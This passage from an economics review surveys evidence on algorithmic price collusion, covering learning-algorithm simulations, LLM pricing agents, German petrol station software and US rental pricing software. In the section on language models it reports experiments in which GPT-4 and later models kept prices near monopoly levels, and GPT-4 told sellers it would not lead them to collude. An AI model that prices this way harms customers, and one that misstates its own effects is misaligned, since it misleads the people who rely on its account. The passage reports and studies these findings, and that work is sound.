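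Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and popular among computer scientists, and admitted that little is known about the software firms actually use. Other methods often give a different result. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible pairings for ten million rounds. Their market was harsher than Calvano's, with identical products and all customers going to the cheapest seller. Twenty-five of the 28 pairings ended at or near the competitive price. One of the methods, PPO, aims at long-run profit as Q-learning does, and it also priced competitively against a copy of itself. The harsher market is probably not the whole explanation, because Q-learning still had a profit gain above 77% in Calvano and colleagues' simulations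 when the products were perfect substitutes.

Small changes in design matter even within Q-learning. Fish and colleagues report that John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the outcome can change substantially if the programs have the information that buyers purchase less at higher prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a related finding that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns from counterfactual payoffs, meaning what it would have earned at prices it did not charge. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the profit it actually made.

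In Bichler and colleagues' tournament, pairs of programs that used counterfactual payoffs reached the competitive price within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits needed a median of 600,000. At least in that market, the extra information that sped up learning also led to competitive prices, which weakens the idea that better software will simply collude faster.

The same tournament contains an example of high prices without collusion. Two copies of UCB, a method that favours prices whose profit might still turn out to be high, stayed near the highest allowed price, although each learned only from its own profits and so had no way to punish a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues would not call this collusion, and they expect firms to drop programs that grossly fail to maximise profit. That seems right if the firm notices the failure, but a firm whose program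 earns close to the monopoly profit may not look for a mistake, and its customers pay the high price whether it results from collusion or a mistake.

### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models avoid the long training period because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. Fish and colleagues had a GPT-4 agent set prices for each of two firms in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Before choosing a price each round, each agent saw up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or what kind of competitor it faced. A run lasted 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours at one price every five minutes.

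The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Neither version would look suspicious to a lawyer. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain works out to about 55%.

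The agents' notes suggested that avoiding price wars was one reason for the high prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The effect is clear but too small to account for most of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

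Fish and colleagues found less evidence of punishment than there was in the Q-learning experiment. They estimated from ordinary play how an agent's price followed its rival's, rather than forcing a price cut on agents whose prices had settled. With the more profitable instructions, a cut of 0.10 by the rival was followed by a cut of only about 0.01 in the next round, and with the other instructions by a cut of about 0.002. They use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without human design, a looser standard than Calvano and colleagues'.

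It is also unclear how far the agents weigh present and future profit as economic theory assumes. In one test, Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make collusion harder. The average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the more profitable instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 43%. That is well below GPT-4's profit gain with the same instructions, but still far from competitive. Related experiments found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's and Google's models. The tendency also extends beyond pricing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that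 chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them.

Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on how a firm sets up the model. In one setup, much like Fish and colleagues', the model saw the full recent history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in the market where the cheapest seller takes everything. In the other setup, the model saw a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices, which the system used for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Two of these agents soon ended up near the competitive price.

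The researchers changed the features one at a time in the milder market with differentiated products to see which difference mattered. Prices stayed high when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price, and fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the full history with a summary. They ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, an authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could miss what was keeping prices up.

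The arrangement that led to competitive prices was also profitable against four older, standard learning methods. Over 2,000 rounds, it took 71% to 72% of the industry's profit, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. A firm might therefore adopt a language model for reasons unrelated to collusion, and the effect on prices would depend on what its competitors used.

Most of these experiments pair two copies of the same agent, which probably makes coordination easier. Fish and colleagues also paired agents with different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the more cautious instructions charged more and earned less than its rival, so its owner would have had a reason to change the instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests a wider range of differences between agents. Equally patient agents running the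 DeepSeek-R1 model kept prices about 22% above the competitive level. Collusion weakened when one agent was less patient than the other or had less access to past prices, but a difference in model size could strengthen it.

A seller can't rely on a model's own answer about whether it will lead to collusion. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and got the answer that it would not and that fixing prices with competitors is illegal in many jurisdictions. That answer came from GPT-4, the same model that had kept prices high in their experiments. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but researchers have little public data on how these systems affect prices because they are so new.

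## Did margins rise when German gasoline stations adopted pricing software?

In the experiments, programs learned to keep prices high in simulated markets. It is harder to tell whether pricing software has done this in a real market, because firms rarely reveal what software they use. The best-known attempt concerns German gasoline stations.

### The petrol examples at the roundtable

The roundtable's examples from Chile, Germany and Australia concerned published prices, not pricing software. Ezrachi and Stucke gave the details in their paper for the meeting.

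Chile made stations post their prices on a government website from February 2012, and margins rose by 10% on average. They rose most in poorer areas, where drivers seldom compared prices, and least in richer areas, where drivers often did. Germany has required stations since 2013 to report every price change immediately to a national transparency unit, which passes the data to apps and websites. One study found that petrol prices then rose by 1.2 to 3.3 cents a litre relative to a control group, though other researchers disagree about the rule's effect.

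Since 2001, gasoline stations in Perth, Australia, have had to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and keep them fixed for 24 hours. BP, the market leader, experimented until its rivals followed it in raising prices every Thursday. A stable pattern formed 12 years after the scheme began. Fast reactions cannot explain the coordination, because no station could respond to a rival's price cut on the same day. The case also counts against Ezrachi's proposal to slow down price changes, because fixing prices for a whole day did not prevent tacit collusion.

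Only one of Ezrachi and Stucke's petrol examples involved pricing software in use. Stations in Rotterdam used a program from the Danish company a2i Systems, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2017 that their prices sometimes rose or fell together within a few hours. Ezrachi and Stucke called this evidence anecdotal. Prices at stations that face the same changes in demand might move together anyway.

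### Finding the stations that used software

According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used the transparency unit's data to compare prices before and after. They circulated a first paper in 2020, and the final version is Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Their data cover every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

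The data do not show which stations bought the software, so the economists looked for stations that suddenly began to price differently. In the January 2021 version, they used three markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how large the changes were on average
- how quickly the station responded when a rival changed its price

For each marker, they tested every week in a long period around 2017 and picked the week with the strongest statistical evidence of an abrupt change. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks picked for at least two of its markers were within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

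The economists later changed the markers. The version accepted by the journal used four, according to Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary, an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The economists kept the number of daily price changes and the speed of response to rivals, dropped the size of changes, and added how strongly prices responded to shocks in crude oil prices and in local weather. With these markers, about 20% of stations counted as adopters.

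A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also run a more profitable station for other reasons, which would exaggerate the software's effect on margins. Another might buy it because local competition was getting tougher and margins were already falling, which would hide the effect.

Economists address this with an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with the station's margin. Assad and colleagues based theirs on the decision by a brand's headquarters to adopt the software. Brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, and a headquarters decision should not depend on the manager or market at any one station. The researchers could not observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that appeared to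 have adopted.

The instrument fails if headquarters made other changes at the same time that affected margins. This is hard to rule out, because a brand that promotes pricing software is probably reconsidering its prices in general. As a check, the economists replaced the instrument with the availability and quality of local broadband, which most of the software needs. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

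### Margins by number of competitors

The margin here is the retail price minus the wholesale price. A station with no competitor in its postal code had no statistically significant rise in its margin after adoption, and its highest prices fell. Stations with competitors earned higher margins after adoption. In markets with two stations, margins rose if both adopted but did not change on average if only one did. The 2024 article reports the same pattern for markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

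The pattern stayed the same from version to version, but the estimates grew.

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise in small markets where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2020 | 9%, only where there were competitors | 28%, two stations |
| January 2021 | 9% across all adopters | 38%, two stations |
| Accepted version, as summarised in 2023 | About 15% across all adopters | Almost 40%, two or three stations |

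The figures in the first row come from the abstract of Assad and her coauthors' first working paper. News reports and policy papers may cite any of the three sets. The average effect rose from 9% to about 15% after the economists changed the markers they used to identify adopters, so it seems to depend a good deal on which stations they counted.

These are percentages of a small margin, so they overstate what drivers would have noticed. In the January 2021 version, the 38% rise in margins was 3.2 cents a litre, and the average price in those markets went up by 4 cents. That adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, or just under 3% if petrol costs €1.40 a litre.

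### Softer competition or better forecasting?

Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software, as one would expect if it made them compete less. The economists found no rise when only one of the two adopted, or at stations without competitors. Software could also raise margins without affecting competition, for instance by predicting demand or wholesale costs better than a manager can, but better predictions should have helped in those two cases too.

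The comparison with local monopolies is imperfect because a station that is alone in its postal code may have a competitor just over the boundary. The result for two-station markets is more convincing because it comes from comparing markets of the same size.

They also found that where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with its own cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This resembles the punishment of price cuts in the simulations, but is milder.

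The economists had used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption, so they were bound to find some faster responses among the adopters. This method does not explain why the stations responded faster only to price cuts, which is the more telling part of the finding.

Margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. In the December 2020 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues took this delay as a sign that the software had learned not to compete. They argued that software that was merely unable to compete well would have raised margins immediately. They also compared the delay with the slow learning in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

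The comparison is loose, because a station that changed its price 20 times a day would get through only 7,300 rounds in a year, less than 1% of what Calvano's programs typically needed. If the German software did learn to keep prices high, it must have learned faster, perhaps from the past data that suppliers use to train it. Most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the delay would leave only about six months of higher margins to observe in a typical market. Clark and Ershov do not mention the delay in their 2023 summary.

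### Other explanations for the German result

Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, without observing the software itself. A station could therefore look like an adopter if it began to watch its rivals closely and change prices more often by hand, or if it responded to some other change in the market in mid-2017. Random misclassification would not produce a rise in margins only where every station adopted, but a change in how local rivals competed might, because it could affect both margins and the pricing behavior used to identify adopters.

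The economists also do not know whether stations in the same market used the same program. If they did, the supplier may have been the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and the study would then provide little evidence on whether separate programs learn to collude. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help settle this. They say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

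Prices can also rise without collusion because some sellers react faster than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) found that some online retailers had technology to change prices more often and respond automatically to rivals. They built a model in which firms differ in speed and choose rules that set their prices according to their rivals' prices. Even simple rules could lead to higher prices in a Markov perfect equilibrium, where firms respond only to the current state of the market and so cannot punish a rival for something it did earlier.

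A law review article, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022), explains how prices can exceed the competitive level without collusion when one firm changes its prices faster than the other. The slow firm knows that the fast one can undercut any price it sets, so it has little to gain from a low price. It charges more than the competitive price and accepts that it will lose some customers. The fast firm then sets a price below its rival's but still above the competitive level, and both firms earn more.

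Brown and MacKay's explanation does not fit the German result well, because it implies that margins should rise when only one of two stations adopts the software, and Assad and colleagues found no change in that case. Their broader point is harder to dismiss. If both stations' software follows a fixed rule of matching price cuts, it can discourage those cuts without having learned anything. But such a rule would work from the first day, so the year's delay before margins rose counts against this explanation too, unless people spent that year adjusting the rules.

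The German study is therefore good evidence that competition softened where all the local stations changed how they set prices. It is weaker evidence that software caused this, and even weaker evidence that the software learned to collude.

### Newer evidence from US rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (February 2026) wrote that the German study was the only other empirical research on algorithmic collusion they knew of. Their paper examines American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, including those that used software from RealPage, the company renters later sued. They collected adoption data by hand from industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles, so they did not have to infer adoption from prices. The data also identified which program a landlord used.

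They first compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged lower rents than those without it and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, landlords with the software charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. One would expect software that responds faster to the market to lower rents in a recession, and coordination cannot explain those lower rents.

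The economists then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more landlords used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. This pattern suggests coordination, because faster responses alone would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. However, higher local costs could also raise rents and leave more apartments empty.

To separate the two, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They used this to calculate what each building's costs must have been if its landlord maximised only its own profit, and if all users of the same program maximised their profits jointly. They then checked which set of costs was more plausible. The test favoured joint maximisation among users of the same program, for both leading programs before RealPage acquired the second one in December 2017. They found no significant coordination between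 users of different programs. Any coordination therefore seems to have come from sharing a supplier, not from separate programs learning to cooperate.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced by the software. That comes to almost $1.3 billion a year for 4.2 million apartments, although the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion. The monthly figure is also uncertain, since their conference slides from six days later put it at $53. The two estimates are about 1.7% and 3.7% of the average rent in the ten cities, which was $1,431. An article in the trade publication PYMNTS suggests that the effect might be small because apartment buildings are usually almost full. A landlord therefore has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords gain less by coordinating.

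None of these figures measures the software's overall effect on rents, which would include the lower rents in downturns. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise estimates only the effect of coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the algorithms, and in their slides they call the results "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Landlords who pool their data also learn more about demand, which can change rents even if each landlord still maximises its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim are now working with two other economists to separate this effect from collusion, and describe the approach in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).
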